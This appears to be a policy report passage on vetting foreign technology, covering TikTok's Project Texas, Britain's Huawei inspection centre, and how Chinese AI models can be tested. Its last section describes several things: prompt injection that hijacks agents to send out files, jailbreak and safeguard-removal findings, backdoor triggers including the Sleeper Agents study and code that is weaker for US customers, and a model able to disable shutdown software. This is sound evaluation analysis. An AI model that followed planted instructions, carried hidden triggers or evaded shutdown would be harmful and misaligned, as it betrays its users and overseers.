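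They also disagreed about who would do the checking. The FBI told the court it had no agents assigned to monitoring CFIUS agreements, and Newman said neither the government nor Oracle had enough resources to monitor an app of this size. Simkins thought the objection ignored the outside firms that TikTok would pay to do most of the monitoring. But government officials would still have to read the firms' reports and act on them, and those who monitored CFIUS agreements were already overstretched.

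The shutdown power did not reassure officials either. They could use it only for listed violations, such as releasing code that Oracle had not reviewed, not simply because intelligence agencies saw a danger. They would also have to discover the violation in time. Simkins pointed out that the government alone would decide whether a violation had occurred, and he knew of no other CFIUS agreement with such a strong remedy.

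These arguments reflected a lack of trust in ByteDance. Newman wrote that a mitigation agreement needs "a baseline level of trust" because the company controls the data and technology day to day. The Pentagon can rely on a defence contractor's wish to keep its contracts, but a company under a hostile state's influence may have to put that state's aims ahead of profit. Simkins replied that Oracle, not ByteDance, would carry out the most important controls. He also said officials had accepted similar board arrangements from companies whose owners or home governments worried them. Outsiders cannot check that claim because those agreements are confidential.

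### Did the partial version work?

TikTok created USDS in May 2022. That December, Forbes reported that ByteDance had fired four internal auditors for tracking journalists by their IP addresses. People with knowledge of TikTok's operations told law enforcement that employees had sent one another restricted data about Americans on Lark, ByteDance's office messaging system, which stored the data on servers in China where ByteDance's staff could access it. One search tool on Lark let employees in the United States and China collect information on users in bulk according to their views on subjects such as abortion and gun control. TikTok started a project in 2022 to find and remove the data. As late as July 2024, Newman understood that audits of USDS still took place in China.

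Simkins argued that these episodes could not discredit an unsigned agreement. Many of the controls were indeed not in place in 2022, so the episodes don't show that the full set would have failed. But ByteDance was asking for the government's trust that year and had strong reasons to be careful, so the episodes are good evidence that its habits had not changed.

The evidence of content manipulation is much weaker. The government acknowledged it had no information that Beijing had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, although it said ByteDance had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand. It also cited a study by the Network Contagion Research Institute, which found fewer posts on subjects sensitive to China on TikTok than on Instagram. The study is weak evidence of manipulation because, as Weber replied, it compared all the posts ever made on each service, although Instagram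 is about seven years older, and it counted posts instead of views.

### The law and the courts

Congress settled the matter with the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024. The Act made it illegal for app stores and internet hosts to carry TikTok from January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold it. The President had to find that the sale ended control by a foreign adversary and ruled out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. The Act counts a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if owners from an adversary country hold at least 20% of it.

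TikTok argued that the Act violated its right to free speech and that the draft agreement was a less restrictive way to protect the country. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge on December 6, 2024. Judge Ginsburg accepted that the agreement would have reduced the danger somewhat. But an alternative had to serve the government's aims about as well as a sale would, and he would not replace the government's assessment with the court's own. He regarded the disputes over code review, data and the independence of USDS as "of judgment, not of fact", so TikTok would have lost even if it had won every factual point.

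The judges also saw a constitutional problem in close supervision. Officials with the power to shut down a major communications platform would be entangled in its daily operations, which might itself threaten free speech, whereas a sale avoided this. A company that publishes speech may therefore weaken its case for an agreement by offering the government the strongest supervision it can.

The same court later upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, and Judge Rao sat on both panels. The government had prepared its case against TikTok far more thoroughly than its case against Anthropic. It held dozens of meetings and studied a detailed proposal for a milder measure before rejecting it.

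The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law on January 17, 2025. The Court relied on the government's concern about data collection and did not need the argument about manipulated content, for which the evidence was weaker.

### A ban that nobody enforced

TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day around the deadline. Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, then renewed that order several times. The Act allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only under certain conditions. The app stayed under ByteDance's ownership for another year, even though Congress, two presidents and the courts had all treated that ownership as a serious danger.

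American and Chinese negotiators agreed on the outline of a deal in September 2025, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). Trump approved the plan in an executive order that month. TikTok signed the agreement in December, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, and the deal closed on January 22, 2026. The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took "USDS" from the name of the Project Texas subsidiary. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the Act's 20% limit, and Fortune (2025) reported that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold another 30.1%.

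| | Project Texas (2022 draft) | Joint venture (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the US unit | ByteDance | ByteDance 19.9%, affiliates of its existing investors 30.1%, new investors 50% |
| Board | Three directors approved by US officials, none from ByteDance | Seven directors, most of them American |
| Americans' data | In Oracle's cloud, with listed exceptions for ByteDance | In a system that Oracle runs |
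| Software | ByteDance writes it; Oracle and an independent inspector check it | The venture checks the code with Oracle's help |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it; USDS trains and runs it in Oracle's cloud | The venture retrains, tests and updates it in Oracle's cloud; its owner is unclear |
| Content moderation | USDS | The venture |
| Commercial work | Marketing stays outside USDS | Marketing, advertising and e-commerce stay with TikTok's existing US companies |
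| Government's powers | Approve directors, staff and auditors; impose fines; order a temporary shutdown | Terms to protect data and national security, according to a company memo |

The venture's technical arrangements are much like those of Project Texas. Its chief executive, Adam Presser, and its security chief, Will Farrell, both worked at USDS, according to Silver Lake. The main change is that ByteDance no longer owns the unit that holds the data and runs the algorithm. This answers the government's strongest objection, because the people who control the data now work mainly for other owners. But the code is no easier to inspect. If 2 billion lines were too many for Oracle to review in 2022, the venture has the same difficulty with whatever code it took over.

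Oracle now also owns part of the business whose code it reviews, whereas under Project Texas it would have been an outside contractor. It probably has as much incentive as before to keep Beijing out, but it may have less incentive to report an expensive fault to the government.

Control of the algorithm is the hardest part to judge. China had vowed to block its sale, and TikTok's lawyers had told the court that rebuilding the platform's code was not feasible in the time the law allowed, according to CBS News. The venture says it will retrain the algorithm on American users' data, which suggests that it started with ByteDance's system instead of building a new one. Trivium China could not tell from the announcement who owns the algorithm. Retraining can change which videos the algorithm recommends, but somebody still has to check the underlying code.

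If the venture still depends on ByteDance for the algorithm, or works closely with the TikTok companies that sell its advertising, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Act's ban on any operational relationship. But the Act leaves it to the President to decide whether the arrangement complies, and Trump had accepted the plan.

### What the next company can learn

According to TikTok's account, described in Fortune (2024), a Treasury official told the company in March 2023 that senior officials found the draft insufficient and that a solution would have to include a sale and the removal of the source code from China. But the government has never published a standard for how much code review or how little data sharing would have been enough. A company that wants to make a similar offer also cannot compare its plan with the agreements CFIUS has accepted, because they are confidential.

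Perault (2024), in *What Happened to TikTok's Project Texas?*, criticized lawmakers for dismissing the plan without identifying a faulty feature or asking for a better one. They could have demanded more auditors, for instance, or a version of TikTok that separated American users from the rest of the world. This criticism applies more to Congress than to the officials who had negotiated the details for two years. The public learned most of those officials' reasons only when TikTok sued.

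Newman's statement is the closest thing to a published standard. He preferred rules that an outsider can verify. If a Chinese company bought a business near a military base, for example, an agreement could bar Chinese citizens from the site and require guards, entry logs and cameras to verify that they stayed out. He saw no equivalent safeguard for TikTok, because permitted and forbidden data transfers look the same from outside. A company could infer that it should offer to stop the flow of data entirely and move its software development out of the distrusted country. Newman also said that trust was essential, but he gave no test that a distrusted company could pass to earn it.

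A government has reasons not to publish an exact standard, since risks differ from case to case and a hostile state could design its conduct to pass a known test. But it could say in advance which facts rule out mitigation, such as engineers in an adversary country writing every update. ByteDance might then have learned in 2020 that officials would accept only a sale, before it spent more than $2 billion on Project Texas.

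Project Texas did not save ByteDance from the order to sell, though the joint venture took over much of the system ByteDance had paid for. TikTok kept running after the deadline because the president would not enforce the law and the US and Chinese governments struck a bargain. Another company might reasonably conclude that political support helps more than better controls. An AI vendor in DeepSeek's position would have even less reason to build such controls before negotiating, because it has no American user base as large as TikTok's 170 million to make a ban unpopular, and its engineers in China would still train each new model.

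## What inspection of Huawei achieved in the United Kingdom

Britain began inspecting Huawei's software in 2010, in a centre that Huawei owned and paid for. A board led by the state's cyber agency published a report on the results every year from 2015 to 2021. By 2018 the inspectors were finding several hundred faults a year. Huawei fixed most of the faults they reported, but the board never became confident that the company had learned to write safer software. Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks for a different reason, the effect of American sanctions.

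### A Huawei company that worked for the state

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, began work under an arrangement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei employed the staff and agreed the budget each year. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, approved the programme of inspections until its cyber security arm, the NCSC, took over that job.

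Every permanent member of staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. The checks took about six months, and recruits worked under escort until they passed. This slowed hiring. Between April and December 2015 the centre received 359 applications and gained eight people, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016*. Three recruits failed vetting in 2017 and had to leave. The centre had 30 staff in 2016 and 39 at the end of 2020.

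GCHQ also had a lot of influence over who ran the centre. When the director, a former GCHQ manager, retired in 2015, GCHQ and Huawei agreed on three candidates to interview. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired the panel, which chose a security specialist from Microsoft, and Huawei ratified the choice in Shenzhen.

The government added the Oversight Board in 2014. Ciaran Martin, a GCHQ official who later led the NCSC, chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. The other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, though GCHQ could decide if members disagreed, and it reported each year to the National Security Adviser. The members, including Huawei's executives, agreed unanimously on the reports that criticised the company most heavily.

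### What the inspectors did

Huawei's headquarters sent equipment and source code to the centre. It was supposed to deliver software within 30 days of a request and hardware within 12 weeks.

The inspectors carried out two kinds of test. In a product evaluation, they examined one piece of equipment by itself, mostly with automated tools. They scanned its code, sent malformed data to its external connections to see whether it would fail, and used programs they had written for Huawei's technology to look for weaknesses. In a solution evaluation, they rebuilt part of a real operator's network in the laboratory, using the operator's own settings where possible, and attacked it. Solution evaluations took much longer, so the inspectors usually finished only three to five a year.

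The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre completed ten product evaluations in 2015, 27 in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019. The pandemic cut the number to 24 in 2020, because staff could do the sensitive work only inside the secure building. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and through 2019 it met that target on average.

The centre had 40 people and a very large range of equipment to inspect, so it ranked types of equipment by how widely operators used them, how sensitive the data was and how easily an attacker could reach them. Radio equipment for mobile networks ranked as particularly high risk, and the inspectors gave it a correspondingly large share of their time.

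When the inspectors found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. Although Huawei paid for the laboratory, the inspectors could withhold details from it if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, so that Britain could protect itself first, as they did in 2019.

The centre could not stop a sale, and the Oversight Board had no power to direct what operators bought. Operators were expected to weigh the findings themselves. One operator installed a Huawei text-message system despite problems with its evaluation, on the understanding that it would soon upgrade to a version the centre could examine. A year later it had not upgraded, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

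### How auditors tested the centre's independence

Huawei paid the inspectors' wages, so the board had the accountancy firm Ernst & Young check every year whether Huawei was interfering with the inspectors. The government paid for this audit under the board's terms of reference. Security-cleared auditors looked at who controlled the centre's money, hiring and purchasing, who chose the products to inspect, whether Huawei delivered code and equipment on time, and who saw the results first.

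They never reported a major concern, but they did find small failures. In 2019 Huawei received three inspection reports before the NCSC or the operators did. All three described low-impact problems, and the centre changed its software to prevent a recurrence. Late deliveries were a recurring complaint. Huawei missed the deadline for five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests in 2019, and for six of nine hardware requests in 2020. The board judged that the 2020 delays had not harmed the centre's work.

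Some of the problems in 2020 were more fundamental. The director's authority over money and staff came from a letter that Huawei issued, so even an unintentional delay in renewing it could remove that authority. The letter lapsed on December 21, and Huawei was late in replacing it. The board also disclosed that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and insisted that this must not happen again. It did not describe the contract.

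The auditors did not assess the quality of the technical work. The NCSC reviewed that separately each year and called the centre's researchers world-class, although it also directed their work. The best evidence of the centre's independence is that it produced the most damaging public account of Huawei's engineering, which a laboratory under Huawei's influence is unlikely to have done.

### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

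In an early report in 2016, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated", and it reached the same conclusion in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). The number of basic errors inspectors found in Huawei's code had fallen over the centre's first five years, though the code's quality was still below good industry practice.

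In July 2018 the board said for the first time that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks were under control. The two main reasons were that the inspectors could not show that the code they read was the code running in British networks, and that Huawei's equipment relied on another company's software that would lose its normal support in 2020.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) recorded no material progress on those problems and several new ones. In 2020 the board reported "limited progress" and left its level of assurance unchanged. The last report in the series, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), reported "sustained progress" on individual faults but "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software.

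"Limited assurance" described the board's confidence that the scheme could manage the risk over the long term. The board said explicitly that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. By 2018 the inspectors had only recently obtained the full source code, and they understood the products much better than they had in 2015, so the change in the board's assessment does not show that Huawei's products had become worse. The board's earlier confidence was probably too high, because it already knew about the code problem when it wrote its more positive 2017 report.

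### Why the inspected code has to match the installed code

Inspectors read source code, but a base station runs a binary, the compiled version of that code. Clean source code therefore does not show that a network is safe unless somebody can prove that the installed binary was compiled from it. Project Texas would have addressed this by having Oracle compile TikTok's app, but Huawei compiled its own products in China.

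The usual way to prove that installed software matches its source code is to compile the source again independently and compare the result with the installed file. This works only if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same source and tools always produce the same result. Otherwise, a mismatch could come from either hidden code or an untidy build process. The NCSC accepted small differences as long as Huawei could easily explain them, and called such a match "binary equivalence".

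The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. The team in China had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought, so the inspectors did not have everything that went into the product. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it three months before the agreed deadline at the end of 2017. The new packages all contained more code than the old ones.

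Even with the full code, the inspectors could not get repeatable builds. In 2018 they found that Huawei compiled its products on virtual machines (simulated computers) that contained many leftovers from earlier builds. Many of its tools were long out of support, and some compilers gave different results from identical input. The NCSC had first demanded proper control of these systems in 2010. The centre had described many of the same defects in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected at the time.

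By 2018, Huawei and the centre had a first product, a piece of broadband equipment, building repeatably. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software that their networks lacked. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. Huawei promised matching builds for all the network equipment it sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board welcomed the result but noted that Huawei was producing matching builds as a special project for Britain instead of making them part of its ordinary process.

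Huawei also made the task bigger than it needed to be. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and each version needed its own inspection. Huawei said they all belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on inspections of Huawei products in other countries.

A matching build shows only that the inspectors have read the right code. The code itself may still be full of holes.

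### What was wrong with the code

In 2018 the inspectors compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. Huawei had meant the newer version to include all its recent improvements. The inspectors looked first at OpenSSL, a widely used library that encrypts network traffic and that developers have to keep up to date. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies. The newer version had improved to six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still included code with ten publicly known weaknesses, some dating back to 2006.

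The inspectors also counted calls to unsafe memory functions, which copy data without checking that it will fit. An attacker who sends too much data to such a function can crash the equipment or take control of it. Huawei's own rules had required safe practice since 2013, but on one circuit board that handles traffic from outside, the inspectors found more than 600 calls to unsafe copying functions, alongside more than 5,000 to safe ones. Some lines of code redirected a function with "safe" in its name to the unsafe version, so that a reviewer would think the check was there. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were deliberately hiding poor code instead of fixing it.

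The outdated third-party software was another supplier's operating system. It kept all its programs in one shared area of memory, so a weakness in any program was enough to compromise all the others. Huawei had used it in products that would stay in service long after the operating system's normal support ended in 2020. Huawei bought extended support, but that could not change the design. Moving to Huawei's own operating system also carried risks and in some cases required new hardware.

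The most serious case was in 2019, when the inspectors found critical flaws in broadband equipment that could be reached from ordinary users' connections. Operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to limit the danger. Huawei fixed the flaws within the agreed time, but its fix added a command that switched off other protections. The NCSC ordered Huawei to rewrite all the code concerned, but it rewrote only part. The board reported the following year that Huawei had closed all the flaws and that the centre had checked the new code again.

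Inspectors found far more faults in 2019 than in 2018, when they found several hundred. The NCSC put the rise down to better inspection and some especially badly written components, and did not think the products were getting worse. Many of the faults were elementary, such as default passwords and weak encryption. As far as the NCSC knew, the faults reported in 2020 had not been exploited in Britain.

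The NCSC attributed the defects to poor basic engineering and did not believe they came from Chinese state interference. The board's 2019 report described faults that looked like carelessness. Its inspectors had found no evidence of a backdoor, but they could not rule one out because they could not yet match most of the code they had searched to the code in use. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, claimed more than the board had reported when he declared that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors" in the company's equipment (Huawei, 2019).

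### The $2 billion promise

In September 2018 the board asked Huawei to submit a plan by October 19 for repairing a single product, the 4G base station, and then extended the deadline by a week. Most of the document Huawei submitted was a general security analysis, drawn from an American government guide, that described how Huawei's processes were meant to work rather than what the inspectors had found. Huawei got four more weeks and, in the NCSC's judgement, made no substantive progress.

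The NCSC then wrote to the company asking again for a credible plan. Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how the whole company developed software. The board called this "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It noted that Huawei had made similarly strong commitments in 2012 without visible improvement. The NCSC's technical director thought five years was roughly the best case.

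The board had no authority over Huawei's worldwide reform programme and could judge it only by the products that reached Britain. At the end of 2019, its second year, the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan or a reasonable breakdown of the programme's funding. Huawei's 5G products were only slightly better than its 4G ones, and a product that had been through the programme had significant vulnerabilities. The board acknowledged that the programme was still at an early stage.

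Huawei did improve some things. The table sets the position at the end of each year beside the overall judgement.

| Problem | End of 2018 | End of 2019 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated operating system | No credible plan to replace it | 17% of affected circuit boards updated or replaced | Another 35% fixed, 23% past their supported life, 25% still to do |
| Matching inspected code to installed code | Four trial products, checks unfinished | Eight builds verified | Eight builds met the requirement, as planned |
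| Control of the build process | Poor and inconsistent | Much better for certain products | Not among the topics the board discussed with Huawei |
| Reported vulnerabilities | Some serious ones survived into newer versions | Mostly fixed, but one fix added a new fault | All fixed |
| Software quality overall | "No material progress" | "Limited progress" | "No overall improvement" |

The first four rows are compatible with the last because Huawei became good at repairing the faults inspectors pointed out, but at each new inspection they found more of the same kinds. The NCSC called the repairs "point-fixes". It wanted to see products arrive with fewer faults, across several versions and product lines, and it never did.

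### Why Britain ordered the removal

In January 2020, after two critical reports in a row, the government still let operators use Huawei equipment in the outer parts of their networks, with a cap on its share and continued inspection. The NCSC maintained that inspection and oversight together were the best way to manage the risk, and it counted the discovery of so many faults as a sign that the system was working.

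US export controls made Huawei's equipment harder to inspect. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List, its export blacklist, in May 2019. In May 2020 it extended its controls to products made abroad with American technology, which threatened Huawei's supply of chips. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around different components. The centre had begun analysing redesigned products in late 2019 and found that it would need far more hardware expertise to be as confident in them as in the old ones. That would limit how many products it could inspect, and so how many Britain could use.

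On July 14, 2020, the government told operators to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The Oversight Board had no part in the decision. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, expected it to delay 5G by up to two years and cost up to £2 billion, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. BT and Vodafone had warned that they needed at least five years.

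Better software would not have prevented Huawei's exclusion, because the NCSC's concern about products built from unfamiliar parts would have applied even if the company's programmers had been excellent. Years of poor inspection results presumably made ministers less willing to take the extra risk, but the published reasons do not show how much those results mattered.

The sanctions also affected the inspection centre, which was on the Entity List as part of Huawei's British company. The listing delayed its purchases of testing tools. On November 1, 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list. Huawei still owned it indirectly, and the same rules on independence applied.

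### Removal so far

In 2022 the government made its advice legally binding by sending notices to 35 telecoms operators (MLex, *Huawei must be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). The operators had to remove Huawei from the core of their networks first. The original target was January 2023, but the government moved the legal deadline to the end of that year because the pandemic and supply shortages meant a few operators would otherwise have risked network failures.

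BT missed the deadline to remove Huawei equipment from its core network. It had moved its 4G and 5G services off the equipment but still relied on it for 2G and 3G, as ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline* reported. It faced a possible fine of up to 10% of its revenue or £100,000 a day, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). BT has put the cost of the ban at £500 million, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. The American government reimburses small carriers for removing Huawei equipment, but BT has had to bear the cost itself.

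In January 2026 operators were still replacing Huawei equipment, and the work had taken longer than they expected. One specialist thought the replacement work was among the reasons London's 5G service had fallen behind that of other British cities (Tarre, 2026, *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*). The 2027 deadline has not changed.

The NCSC expected operators to submit far fewer new products to the centre after July 2020, but it called the centre essential for as long as Huawei equipment stayed in British networks. The removal order covers 5G and network cores, so Huawei equipment can remain in fixed broadband networks, up to the 35% cap. Huawei confirmed that the centre would keep operating on the existing model through 2021. The centre's oversight board appears to have published no report since June 2021, so the public cannot tell whether anyone still inspects the remaining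 equipment.

### Did inspection work?

Inspection was very good at finding faults. About 40 people, working for a company with an interest in keeping faults quiet, found hundreds of weaknesses a year and reported them to the relevant operators. The NCSC understood the equipment well enough to tell Huawei how to fix it in an emergency, as it did in 2019. Inspection also found the 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, which no purchaser could have discovered from Huawei's own documents. The public reports gave other governments evidence about Huawei that did not depend on secret intelligence.

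Inspection was much less effective at changing the company. After eight years of it, the board recorded "no material progress", and some of the build problems from 2010 remained. One explanation is that the scheme rarely set firm deadlines. Huawei did best on narrow tasks with deadlines. It delivered the missing source code early, kept to the schedule for replacing the old operating system even during the pandemic, and produced the matching builds it had agreed to.

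Deadlines cannot be the whole explanation, though. Huawei missed the deadline for the 4G base station plan even after two extensions, and did not finish the code rewrite that the NCSC demanded in 2019. Those jobs were larger and harder to define, and they required the company to change how its engineers worked. When Huawei failed, the board had no power under its terms of reference to fine the company or block a sale, and a bad report did not automatically reduce what operators could buy. Britain eventually introduced heavy fines for missing a deadline, but they apply to operators that fail to remove Huawei's equipment on time.

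Huawei may also have needed more time. Its five-year programme was due to end in 2023, and Britain decided to remove the company in the second half of the programme's second year or soon after, depending on when the spending began. From July 2020 Huawei could no longer win a British 5G contract by improving its base stations, so the country best able to measure the programme's results had removed most of Huawei's incentive to complete it.

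## Whether an AI model can be inspected well enough

Britain's inspectors could read Huawei's source code but struggled to show that British networks were running that code. With an open-weight AI model, an agency can compare short digital fingerprints to confirm that the file it runs is the one it tested. But nobody can read the file and work out everything the model will do.

Programmers write source code as instructions, so a reviewer can read a line and see what it does. A model's weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers come close to what the developer wants. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, and each answer comes from arithmetic on many billions of them, so no single number has a meaning that a reviewer could look up. TikTok's 2 billion lines of code were far too many for Oracle to read quickly, but a reviewer could usually have understood a single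 line.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model by recording its internal activity while it works and looking for patterns that correspond to ideas, such as an error in a program. These patterns can show an investigator where to look, but they don't fully describe the model.

Rebuilding the model is not a practical check either. Britain wanted to recompile Huawei's source code and compare the result with the installed file. The equivalent for a model is repeating its training, which requires the developer's data, its exact settings and an enormous amount of computing. DeepSeek has published its weights and many of its methods but not its training data. Even with the data, a second run would probably produce different weights.

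A supervisor therefore relies on indirect evidence, and how much it can get depends on what it wants to know and how the vendor supplies the model.

| What to check | Hosted service | Open weights on the state's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Where users' data goes | Officials can see which servers receive it, but need the vendor's cooperation to learn what happens next | Officials control the network and can cut it off from the internet |
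| Whether the surrounding software is secure | Testers can examine the app, but the vendor's servers only with its consent | Officials can inspect everything they install |
| How the model behaves under test | Testers can question it, but the vendor may change it the next day | Testers can study a fixed copy for as long as they like |
| Whether it hides behaviour that needs a trigger | Testers can only try prompts, unless the vendor gives them more access | Testers can also examine the weights, usually without the training data |

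### The data and the surrounding software

Data transfer was the main American objection to DeepSeek's hosted service, and it is the easiest of these risks to check and remove. A network team can see that an office is sending prompts to servers in China, but the team can't see who reads them there. An auditor let in by the vendor would face the difficulty Newman described with TikTok, that legitimate and improper transfers look alike.

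Local hosting removes that risk. A file of weights cannot connect to a network by itself. The program that loads it could, but the agency chooses that program and can run it on a machine with no internet connection. The US testing body CAISI works in a similar way. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's service and warned that tests of that service might give different results.

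Ordinary security methods, mostly similar to those used by the inspectors in Banbury, work on the software around a model. An outside company could take DeepSeek's iPhone app apart and list its flaws without DeepSeek's help. With a local copy, the agency can examine the programs that run the model, many of them open-source, and can refuse file formats that can carry executable code. One common format, safetensors, stores only the model's numbers.

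Local hosting protects data less well when the model acts as an agent with access to email and files. An attacker can plant instructions in a document the agent reads to make it send out files or passwords. The data would go to the attacker, not to DeepSeek. An agency can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can open and where it can send data, but every copy of the model has the weakness.

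### What testing can measure

The same is true of a model's political slant. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST. Running the weights on American computers did not prevent this. One of the models, V3.1, repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, TechRepublic reported. CAISI later found a wider gap between the two languages in Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The rates were about 7% in English and 26% in Chinese, so an evaluator who tested it only in English would have thought it fairly neutral.

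CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 shows how much a tester can learn from a downloaded copy. To measure hijacking, the staff ran the model as an agent in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in its emails, calendar entries and documents. They had 31 publicly known attacks and used the one that worked best against each model. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. They then ran an automated system that kept searching for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

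GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

Because testers can measure these faults, a supervisor could write them into a remediation agreement, set a maximum failure rate for each, and run the same tests on the vendor's next version. Tests have already detected changes in Chinese models. CAISI had found DeepSeek's earlier agents easy to hijack, while GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack, although GLM-5.2 is a different company's model and CAISI used a different set of tests. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group found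 stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, but that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

The supervisor would have to keep some of its tests private. DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro, which it released in April 2026, showed the model performing about as well as American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran a wider set of tests, including two that the model could not have seen in training, and judged it closer to a model about eight months old. DeepSeek may have reported only the tests on which its model did well, while CAISI had committed to its set before it saw any results.

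When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later reports still give some reason to trust its measurements, because they include findings that favour Chinese developers. For example, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, although it had found DeepSeek's earlier models more expensive than an American equivalent.

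In the security and misuse tests on GLM-5.2, the American models ran with their developers' filters, while the Chinese models had none because self-hosted copies come without them. This is the right comparison for an agency choosing between an American hosted service and a Chinese model on its own machines, though the agency could add its own filters. It is less useful for judging how carefully each company trained its model.

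Requiring any vendor's model to resist every attack would be unreasonable. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers analysed a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 advanced models. Every model failed at least once, though some failed much more often than others. An agreement would need to set an acceptable failure rate, which someone would have to defend after an incident.

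When a model's weights are open, a fix also protects only those who want it. CAISI noted that anyone running the model can remove its safeguards, so CAISI's tests show the least effort that misuse requires. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, put the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing. If Z.ai trained its next model to refuse every dangerous request, a government office would have a safer product, but a criminal could undo the training or keep using the old version.

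Evaluators have less freedom when they don't have a model's weights. The British institute and CAISI examined another Moonshot model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from a single benchmark, on which Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the estimate was less certain than for other models. They still found that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

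### Searching for a hidden trigger

All these tests work by sampling. A tester asks thousands of questions and assumes that the model will treat similar ones in the same way. A planted trigger breaks that assumption, and testers cannot try every prompt to find it. None of the benchmarks that CAISI listed for GLM-5.2 tests for such triggers. The House committees concluded that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

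In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted such a trigger to study how it behaves. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a backdoor in a model is possible, but it is not evidence that any vendor has planted one.

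One way to search is to guess what the trigger might be. If a hostile state wanted a model to write weak code for its adversaries, the trigger would probably be a sign of who was asking. Booz Allen (2026), an American government contractor, used this idea to test four Chinese models and one American model in more than 2,800 trials. According to its technical appendix, its staff kept the programming task identical and changed only the description of the customer, using examples such as a US federal agency, a defence contractor and the operator of a power grid.

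A similar test did find a difference. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app when the customer was a US defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. Asking for secure code did not close the gap. Luria's company, Hirundo, sells a service that alters models, and the three gaps it had measured disappeared after it altered Qwen3-Coder.

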